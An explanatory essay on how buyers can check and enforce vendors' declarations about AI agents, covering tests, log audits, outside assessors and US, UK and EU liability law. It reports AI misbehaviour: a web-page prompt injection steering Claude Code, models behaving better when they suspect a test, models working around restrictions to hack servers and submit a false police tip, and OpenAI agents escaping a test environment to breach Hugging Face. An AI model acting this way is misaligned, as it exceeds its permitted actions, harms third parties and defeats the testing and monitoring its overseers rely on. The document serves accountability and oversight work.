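Web pages can pose the same danger as invoices. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack in which the coding agent read a web page it had been asked to summarise, then took a series of small steps that each seemed defensible. The agent was running in a mode that lets it choose and use tools without asking, and TNW commented that "nobody approved the chain." A vendor that tests each action separately could miss such an attack, so the tests should include documents written to mislead the agent and should follow the whole sequence of actions.

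#### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. For a random pair of one test and one piece of real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both the models and the people were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots.

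Recognising a test undermines the result only if it changes what the model does. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspecting a test.

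Apollo Research's September 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra, about half of samples, came from different tests, so it does not establish a trend. Such figures also count only the suspicions that a model expresses, so the actual rate may be higher.

Mistaking a real environment for a simulation can be worse than the reverse. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. An invoice agent that mistook a real payment run for a simulation might take risks with real money. Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access, whereas a false statement about access gives the model reason to doubt the rest of what it was told.

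A buyer can make tests harder to recognise by replaying its own past invoices in a copy of its own systems. It could also add a few test invoices to the real queue each night, from a dummy supplier whose bank account it controls. At five a night, 250 working nights without a wrong payment would give an upper bound of 0.24% on the rate of wrong payments. This is slow, but the agent would be working under the conditions the buyer cares about, and the vendor could not prepare it for the specific invoices.

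### Auditing logs of real use

Logs record the agent's real work, so the auditor does not have to judge whether a test was realistic. They also make some lines of a declaration easy to check. For example, a program can compare every payment above $5,000 with the approval records each morning and list any that don't match.

For mistakes that take judgment to recognise, an auditor may read only a sample. If one of a month's 4,000 payments went to the wrong supplier, an auditor who read a random 5% would have a 95% chance of missing it. A better method would be to have software match every payment to its purchase order and give the auditor the doubtful ones.

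An audit can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search did. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But it had overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which it came across in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

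Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A filter for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier scan, although a model from the same family may overlook the same things as the model that made the mistake. The earlier scan failed because of where Anthropic had looked. The buyer of the invoice agent would make the same error by auditing only the payment system if the agent also paid suppliers through a second bank connection.

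#### What Anthropic found in October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases in which models exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a restriction and got round limits in a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents.

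The cases can be used to compare stated limits with conduct. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. A vendor could have declared that such an agent "is designed to stop before submitting a form", which would have correctly described the intention but not the agent's conduct.

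Anthropic took more than two months to discover that one of its models had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. The model submitted the tip on 18 July. CBS News (2026) reports in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, so little harm resulted.

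Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains part of the delay. Anthropic began its review in July with hacking tests, and looked first for incidents as severe as those it had already reported. It turned to milder cases only after finding none. That order is sensible, but an auditor who follows it may find small breaches months late, and an agent that works every night can repeat a small breach many times in those months.

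Rijo also points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report is therefore good evidence that such actions happen, but not of how often. A buyer who asks a vendor for an audit of its logs should ask for the total number of tasks as well as the number of failures.

#### Keeping the logs long enough, and intact

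Auditors can't check logs that the vendor has deleted. If the logs had been kept for only 90 days, Anthropic could still have found the July tip in early October, but the record of the January incident would have been gone by August. Mavračić's validation program rejects a policy card if the logs would expire before the next scheduled review. The seven-year retention period in line 9 of the sample declaration is more than enough for this purpose.

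The agent must also be unable to alter its own record. On 6 October METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools for observing these systems as critical to security. METR staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring of internal agents at Anthropic. A later exercise at OpenAI, which included a Redwood Research employee, also took three weeks. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An ordinary software company's monitoring is unlikely to be better.

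The absence of complaints about an invoice agent is weak evidence that it has kept to its declaration, because even serious actions can go unnoticed. In the first three hacking incidents, two of the organisations had not detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them, and the Philadelphia police were also unaware of the tip. Even when someone does notice an error, such as a supplier who was paid twice, they may be slow to report it.

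### What audits of app privacy labels found

Researchers have checked another kind of self-declaration, Apple's app privacy labels, on a large scale. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to state on a label what data each new or updated App Store app collects and why. Developers write these labels themselves, as a vendor would write a declaration about its agent.

In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch and colleagues compared the privacy labels of 1,687 apps with the data the apps sent. They planted recognisable data on a phone, opened each app without interacting with it and recorded its internet traffic. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, because an app may send much more once someone signs in and uses it.

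*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) studied apps labelled as collecting no data. About 80% contained at least one tracking library, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking domain when first opened. These figures are less conclusive than Koch's because an app can contain a tracking library without using it, and Apple's definition of collecting data excludes some data that the developer doesn't keep.

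Developers can write false labels by mistake. Li and colleagues (2022) watched 12 developers fill in labels and found that they misunderstood Apple's definitions and did not always know what data other companies' code in their apps collected. An integrator has the same gap in its knowledge of a model it did not make. Precise definitions would reduce misunderstandings, but filling that gap requires information from the other company or a measurement of what the finished product does.

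The audits of labels worked because anyone can download an app and watch its traffic. A researcher cannot do this with an agent that works inside a company's payment system. The buyer can watch its own copy, but the contract may bar it from publishing the results. Unless buyers have some way to share what they find, many could discover the same false statement in a declaration without the others learning of it.

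### Giving outside assessors deep access

An outside assessor can examine the records behind a declaration, including tests the vendor never published, and one assessment can serve many buyers. How much the assessor learns depends on the terms of the assessment, as it did in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. For the investigation of the hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to eight weeks of initial access, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and its employees could share confidential information with METR. Questioning staff may matter as much as reading transcripts in an investigation like this, because a transcript won't show why nobody checked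 whether the environment had internet access.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Readers will need to know whether any redaction affected a conclusion. METR's pilot report stated that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

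OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. As this case illustrates, "independently assessed" means almost nothing in a declaration unless the vendor also names the assessor and states what they could see.

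AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for assessors who have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company, and whose payment does not depend on their findings. Anthropic's evaluators include the consultancy Accenture, although the two companies announced a commercial partnership in December 2025. Accenture may do the work well, but it would have to explain how it meets the condition on other business.

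#### Checking claims, or finding out what to claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state its safety claims and that assessors try to verify or falsify them. This is close to checking a declaration line by line. An advantage is that the assessor ends with a public answer to a specific question, which a general review may not give.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse," because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A company can report good results on alignment benchmarks when training has merely taught its models to do well on them. METR gave such benchmarks little weight in its assessment.

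Cotra's objection is strong for claims about a model's deeper tendencies but much weaker for the invoice agent. "The agent cannot pay more than $60,000 in one night without approval" is already a structured claim that an assessor can test without new science, so Apollo's approach would work well for it. For "the agent does not try to deceive its users", an assessor would do better to publish the evidence and let readers judge it, because calling the claim "verified" would suggest more certainty than current methods can provide.

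Both proposals concern loss of control over the most advanced models, as does a METR proposal to tell the public more about such risks. Assessors who work inside OpenAI or Anthropic will not see the settings that a furniture retailer chose for its refund agent. Someone would have to assess the finished product separately, and a small vendor could hardly host six evaluators for months.

Even a few days with the vendor's records could reveal test runs that the vendor left out of its declaration, which no buyer can see from outside. Suppose the true failure rate on mismatched invoices is 0.4%, and the vendor runs its 2,000-invoice test five times with slightly different invoices. The vendor would have about a 40% chance of at least one run with 4 or fewer failures, and it could report that run in the declaration without inventing anything. An assessor with access to the test records would find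 the other four runs.

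## What happens when a declaration is false

A vendor that ran 2,000 tests on its agent five times and declared only the best result, "4 failures in 2,000 tests", would have written nothing untrue. It could still be liable, because courts often treat a half-truth as a false statement. A buyer who reads that figure will assume the vendor isn't hiding four worse results. Whether the buyer gets money back depends on which law it bases its claim on, how the vendor worded the declaration and what else is in the contract.

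Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent a bill for $400,000 and the agent pays it overnight, although line 4 of the declaration rules out unapproved payments above $5,000. US law offers five main ways to take legal action against the vendor, some open only to governments or investors.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who can sue | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an express warranty | The statement was part of the bargain, was untrue and caused a loss | The buyer | Compensation, up to any cap in the contract |
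| Misrepresentation | A false statement of fact led the buyer to sign; for fraud, the vendor also knew it was false or did not care | The buyer | Cancellation of the contract or compensation, and sometimes punitive damages for fraud |
| False Claims Act | The vendor knowingly made a false claim for federal money, and the falsehood was material | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower on the government's behalf | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |
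| Consumer-protection law | The statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | Court orders, refunds and penalties |
| Securities law | A misleading statement mattered to investors, and the company was at fault | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Penalties, or compensation for investors' losses |

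### Warranty and misrepresentation

An express warranty is a promise or statement of fact about a product that forms part of the bargain. The buyer can prove a breach without showing that the vendor was careless or dishonest. A payment log with a $400,000 transfer and no matching approval would be enough, however carefully the vendor had tested the agent. This rule comes from the Uniform Commercial Code's law on goods, which nearly every US state has adopted. Courts disagree about whether software supplied over the internet counts as goods, but a clear promise in a signed contract binds the vendor either way.

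Under the Code, the buyer must complain within a reasonable time after it discovers the breach or should have discovered it. A company that never reads its payment logs could therefore lose a good claim.

A misrepresentation is a false statement the vendor made to the buyer before the buyer signed, and it usually has to be about a present or past fact. "The agent will not pay without approval" is a promise about the future, so one unapproved payment does not make it a misrepresentation. "In 2,000 tests it paid 4 mismatched invoices" is a statement of fact, and it is false if the agent paid 30. Misrepresentation lets the buyer cancel the contract, and proof of fraud often removes a cap on the vendor's liability. But most of the evidence is in the vendor's records, which the buyer may not see until after it sues.

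### The False Claims Act

If the buyer is a federal agency, the vendor is also subject to the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against dishonest contractors. The Act applies to false claims made "knowingly", which includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A manager who, without asking anyone, signed a statement that no old administrator password existed could not use ignorance of the password as a defense.

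The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court called this standard demanding and said that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*, the Justice Department maintains that cybersecurity requirements in contracts are material to payment. An agency could easily weaken the same argument about an AI agent by continuing to pay. If the vendor reports that the approval limit has stopped working and the agency keeps paying the vendor for six months, a court may conclude that the limit wasn't material.

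No False Claims Act settlement over an agent's behaviour appears to exist, but several over cybersecurity are similar. The Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes a settlement with a maker of gene-sequencing machines. The government alleged that Illumina sold machines with vulnerable software and falsely represented that the software met international and US security standards. A false declaration about an agent would likewise misrepresent how a product works.

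The defence contractor LOGZONE gave itself a perfect 110 on the Department of Defense's self-assessment, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors scored it at −170, on a scale that goes down to −203. The company settled for $507,144 in June 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*.

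The aerospace company ILC agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports that ILC allegedly stored sensitive data in the cloud without proper safeguards. The Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) describes a settlement of $2,042,518 over a single network.

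Former employees brought the Illumina, ILC and Honeywell cases to the government, and each received between 18% and 20% of the settlement. The LOGZONE case came from an audit. None of the published accounts mentions a stolen file. So if an engineer who knew a declaration was false reported it, the vendor could face a claim before its agent had made any bad payment.

All four companies settled, so these cases are weak evidence of how a court would rule. ILC's parent company admitted no liability and said it had fixed the problems within months of buying the firm. Cybersecurity is also only a small part of False Claims Act enforcement. The government recovered a record $6.8 billion under the act in fiscal year 2025, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), but most of the money came from health care.

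### False claims to customers

The furniture retailer can't use the False Claims Act, because it is spending its own money. It could complain to the FTC, which can act against deceptive claims made to small businesses as well as to consumers. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. It issued orders on AI products in 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
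|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do the work of a human lawyer | The company never tested whether it could | $193,000 and a notice to customers |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on ordinary text | No payment, but the company needs evidence for future claims |
| accessiBe | Its AI tool made any website accessible to people with disabilities | It did not | $1 million |
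| Evolv | Its AI scanners found weapons and ignored harmless objects | The company overstated what they could do | Some schools could cancel their contracts |

Workado had published a number, so the FTC had a specific claim to test. Evolv's outcome may be the most useful of the four for a buyer, because a school that no longer trusts its scanners mainly wants to stop paying for them. The sums are small partly because in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to win money. But a company that breaks an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation.

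None of these orders concerned what an agent did alone. The FTC's August 2025 complaint against Air AI came closer because the company had said its phone agents could replace human sales staff, but most of the case was about promised earnings and refunds.

### The SolarWinds security statement

The best-known American lawsuit over a written description of a product's safeguards is the SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds. The company had published a "Security Statement" on its website about its passwords, access controls and development practices. In 2020 hackers, widely thought to be Russian intelligence officers, attacked SolarWinds customers by hiding malicious code in an update to its Orion program. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors. It was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual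 in that job (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025, *SolarWinds Dismissed*).

In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims. He treated the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "puffery", vague praise that no sensible reader relies on. But he let the SEC continue with its claims about the company's statements on passwords and access controls. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), those statements were specific, and internal messages and audits contradicted them.

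The specific claims then turned out to be harder to disprove than the SEC had alleged. In 2025 the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had given employees role-based access and enforced password complexity rules. The SEC would also have had to show that the defendants were at least negligent. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that this was difficult because Brown had not drafted the statement and SolarWinds had published it for customers nearly a year before selling shares to the public. The SEC dropped the case for good on 20 November 2025. Its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case.

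Investors did better in a separate class action, which SolarWinds settled for $26 million in 2023, according to BLB&G's *New York City District Council of Carpenters Pension Fund v. SolarWinds Corporation*. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The customers for whom SolarWinds had written it could not recover anything through either case. Securities law probably won't protect a company that buys an agent unless the company also owns the vendor's shares.

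### Three ways to write the same promise

Most buyers have to rely on their contracts, so the outcome of a case can depend on how the declaration is worded. After the $400,000 payment, the buyer would have to prove very different things under each of these three versions of line 4.

| Wording | What the buyer must prove | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent will not pay more than $5,000 without approval" | The agent paid and nobody had approved | The payment log |
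| "The agent is designed to seek approval above $5,000" | The version supplied had no such design, or one that could not have worked | The vendor's design records and its instructions to the model |
| "The vendor will use reasonable efforts to ensure that the agent seeks approval above $5,000" | The vendor did less than a reasonable vendor would have done | The vendor's test records, industry practice and expert witnesses |

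The first version leaves almost nothing to argue about. Under the second, the payment proves little, because a well-designed agent can still make a mistake. Under the third, the vendor can admit that the agent paid and still win by showing that it tested the agent properly. Companies have only recently begun to let agents pay bills, so there is also little agreed practice to compare that testing with.

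"Reasonable efforts" is a fair standard for results that no vendor can guarantee. Will reports that the final version of GSA's AI clause applies it to the vendor's duty to make a model answer factual questions accurately. A payment limit needs a stricter standard because the vendor can enforce it with ordinary software.

"Is designed to" has one advantage for the buyer over "will not," which is only a promise. "Is designed to" describes the product as it is now, so if the design didn't exist, the statement was a misrepresentation and possibly a fraud. A careful buyer would ask for both a description and a promise: "The payment system refuses any payment above $5,000 that lacks an approval, and the vendor will keep it that way throughout the term."

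The vendor will want an exception for changes the buyer makes, which is reasonable when, say, an accounts manager has raised the threshold to $20,000. But an exception for "any modification" could release the vendor just because someone had changed the colour of the approval screen. The exception should apply only if the vendor can show that the change caused the payment.

### Disclaimers, earlier statements and caps

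Software contracts often supply the product "as is", which removes the warranties that the law would otherwise add. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, such a disclaimer generally can't cancel an express promise in the same contract, such as a promise that the vendor's agent will not make payments without approval.

Promises outside the contract are much harder to enforce. An entire-agreement clause states that the signed document contains everything the parties agreed, which usually stops the buyer from enforcing a sales email, web page or system card as a warranty. The buyer can avoid this by attaching a dated copy of the declaration and naming it in the main contract. A general entire-agreement clause usually does not bar fraud claims, but in some US states the buyer loses those too if it specifically agrees that it did not rely on earlier statements.

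The contract's liability cap also limits what the buyer can recover. A common cap is the fees for the previous 12 months, so a buyer that pays $10,000 a month could recover at most $120,000 of its $400,000 loss. It may recover less, because many contracts also exclude "consequential" losses, and the vendor could argue that money sent to a fraudster is a consequential loss. The buyer can settle that argument in advance by having the contract state that any payment made contrary to the declaration is a direct loss.

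GSA's clause also caps the contractor's liability, but only for the cost of decommissioning the system (taking it out of service). If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor owes at most 25% of the value of the affected order for decommissioning. On a $480,000 order, the limit would be $120,000. If removing the agent and moving its work elsewhere cost $200,000, the agency would have to pay the other $80,000. The cap does not apply to money the agent paid to the wrong supplier.

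Fraud can remove a liability cap altogether, as the English case of BSkyB v EDS showed in 2010. The technology company EDS had won a £48 million contract to build a customer-service system for BSkyB, with liability capped at £30 million. The judge found that EDS had dishonestly claimed to have properly estimated how long the job would take. The cap did not cover fraud, and EDS's new owner, HP, settled for £318 million. The entire-agreement clause didn't protect EDS either, because it did not clearly exclude liability for misrepresentation.

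### British and European equivalents

English law also helps buyers who can't prove fraud. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, once the buyer shows that a false statement led it to sign, the vendor must prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A vendor that said its agent could detect forged invoices, but had never tested the agent on them, would probably fail to prove this. A cap on liability in the vendor's standard terms must also be reasonable, although English judges are reluctant to release a large company from terms it could have negotiated.

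The UK has no equivalent of the False Claims Act's triple damages and whistleblower rewards. Prosecutors can charge fraud by false representation, and since September 2025 they have also been able to prosecute a large company for failing to prevent fraud that its employees commit for its benefit. The competition authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, but a business that buys an invoice agent doesn't count as a consumer.

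Contract law in the European Union is mostly national. In Germany, for example, a seller that guarantees a particular quality cannot rely on an exclusion of liability that contradicts the guarantee. The EU's new product liability rules cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. They let individuals claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a company could not use them to recover a wrong payment.

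The AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. None of that money goes to the buyer, but a vendor that describes its agent differently to regulators and customers takes a risk with both.

### Cases about what software did alone

No court appears to have awarded a buyer damages because an agent acted contrary to its vendor's declaration. The closest decision from a senior court may be Quoine v B2C2 (Singapore, 2020). In 2017, after a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a customer's trading program sold currency at about 250 times the market price with no person involved. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. The Court of Appeal enforced Quoine's own terms, which made completed orders irreversible.

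Quoine argued that the customer must have known the prices were a mistake. The court asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and found no such knowledge. That approach works for a program with fixed rules but would be much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote the rule that led it to pay a particular invoice.

In a smaller case in 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. A retailer whose agent promises a refund should therefore expect to owe the customer the money, regardless of what it can later recover from the vendor.

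Two American cases concern companies accused of understating how much human help their systems needed. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders required human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because the company had cooperated. Three months later, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases without human intervention. They alleged that workers in the Philippines were completing the purchases by hand. This kind of falsehood also matters to buyers, because the undisclosed workers may be reading their invoices.

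#### California's suit against OpenAI

California has brought the largest case so far about agents acting unattended. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents took part over about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

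Part of the suit is about false statements. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. Bonta also alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. If so, the public disclosures could have misled readers about how often agents escaped, even if each one was accurate. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public material.

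OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. The case was 19 days old on 5 December, and the allegations remain unproven.

California is seeking court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, the two defendants would owe about $265,000 combined, a very small amount for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading message that reached the public, the penalty could be far larger. In an earlier California case over surgical mesh, Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication.

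Other states have also acted. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena over the attack in August, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states. The Florida Attorney General had sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack. According to PPC Land (2026), that suit concerns ChatGPT's risks to the public but also alleges fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

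### What a false declaration costs the vendor

A small vendor is unlikely to attract an attorney general's attention, so its main worry is a claim from the buyer. With the $400,000 payment and the $120,000 cap, if buyers detect and pursue one breach in five, the vendor's expected cost per breach is $120,000 × 0.2 = $24,000. The buyer bears the other $376,000 on average.

An honest declaration also costs the vendor money. Suppose proper tests cost $15,000, and admitting the agent's weaknesses creates a one-in-ten chance of losing a contract worth $200,000 in profit, an expected loss of $20,000. The expected cost of honesty is then $35,000. If the agent makes one such payment during the contract, the vendor is $11,000 better off with a false declaration.

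| Conditions | Calculation | Expected cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | $120,000 × 1/5 | $24,000 |
| Buyers pursue one breach in two | $120,000 × 1/2 | $60,000 |
| No cap | $400,000 × 1/5 | $80,000 |
| No cap, and one breach in two | $400,000 × 1/2 | $200,000 |
| Triple damages without a cap | $1,200,000 × 1/5 | $240,000 |

With the cap in place, honesty costs the vendor less than a false declaration once buyers pursue about 29% of breaches. A buyer can inexpensively raise the share it pursues by having a program compare payments with approvals every morning. Even triple damages would leave the vendor paying less than the full loss on average, because four breaches in five would still cost it nothing.

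The comparison also depends on how many customers the vendor has, because one set of tests can serve them all. With ten customers, an honest declaration costs $21,500 per customer, slightly less than the $24,000 for a false one. But if only one contract in ten ever involves such a payment, the expected cost of a false declaration falls to $2,400 per contract.

One in five is plausible even though most companies would notice a missing $400,000, because the buyer also has to prove what happened and decide that a lawsuit is worth the trouble. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so a claim for at most $120,000 may not be worth bringing. The cap therefore protects the vendor both by limiting what it pays and by discouraging claims.

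A buyer with some bargaining power could ask for a separate, higher liability cap for breaches of the declaration. A smaller buyer might get a fixed credit, such as $2,000 off the next bill for every unapproved payment above the limit. Courts may refuse to enforce a fixed sum out of proportion to the likely harm, but a modest one saves the buyer from suing.

The calculation leaves out the vendor's reputation and treats a false declaration as deliberate. Many false declarations will be honest mistakes, as many false app privacy labels seem to have been. The prospect of paying $24,000 can still give a careless vendor a reason to check before it signs.

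### Whether liability makes vendors write less

A vendor that fears a lawsuit can also protect itself by promising less. In the SolarWinds case, the court dismissed the claims about vague statements in blog posts, but the claims about specific statements on passwords were litigated for another 16 months. A lawyer who read that decision might well advise a vendor to replace "will not pay more than $5,000 without approval" with "takes payment security seriously".

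Liability could also discourage vendors from looking for problems. Industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would turn honest internal risk assessments into evidence against the people who wrote them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. Tannenbaum and Rudawski also mention concern about a chilling effect on security teams. An agent's vendor might skip the test on forged invoices because a bad result would be dangerous to have on file.

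These fears come from companies and their lawyers, who would benefit from lighter liability, and nobody appears to have measured how much less companies wrote as a result. Vendors still have a real incentive to write less, and it is strongest where they decide what to write, as SolarWinds did on its website.

Required fields remove much of that freedom. If a buyer's form has a field for the largest payment the agent can make without approval, the vendor has to give a figure or leave an obvious gap, because a phrase like "takes payment security seriously" doesn't answer the question. The form should also allow "not tested" as an answer. A truthful "not tested" can't expose the vendor to a claim for misrepresentation, and it shows the buyer where to be careful. A vendor could write it in every field, but would then have to explain to the buyer why anyone should give the agent access to a bank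 account.

Protecting vendors that promptly correct false declarations makes them less afraid to look for problems. The False Claims Act already offers similar protection: a company that reports its own violation within 30 days of learning about it, and cooperates fully before any case begins, can face double damages instead of triple. The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million after it delayed correcting a security score it had reported as 104. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it corrected the record only in June 2023, after it had received a subpoena.

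A contract for an agent could say that if the vendor finds that a line of its declaration is wrong and tells the buyer within, say, two working days, the buyer gives up any extra penalty for the false statement but keeps its claim for money already lost. The vendor would then have a reason to run the test on forged invoices and report a bad result, and the buyer could lower the payment limit before the next night's run.

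Since 1995, American securities law has protected companies' forecasts if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them, and many companies have responded with pages of standard warnings. A vendor protected on the same terms might attach a warning that "the agent may make errors" to every line of its declaration. A vendor's protection should therefore apply only to a correction that identifies the incorrect line, the versions affected and the new figure, because a buyer can't decide whether to switch off an agent based on a general warning.
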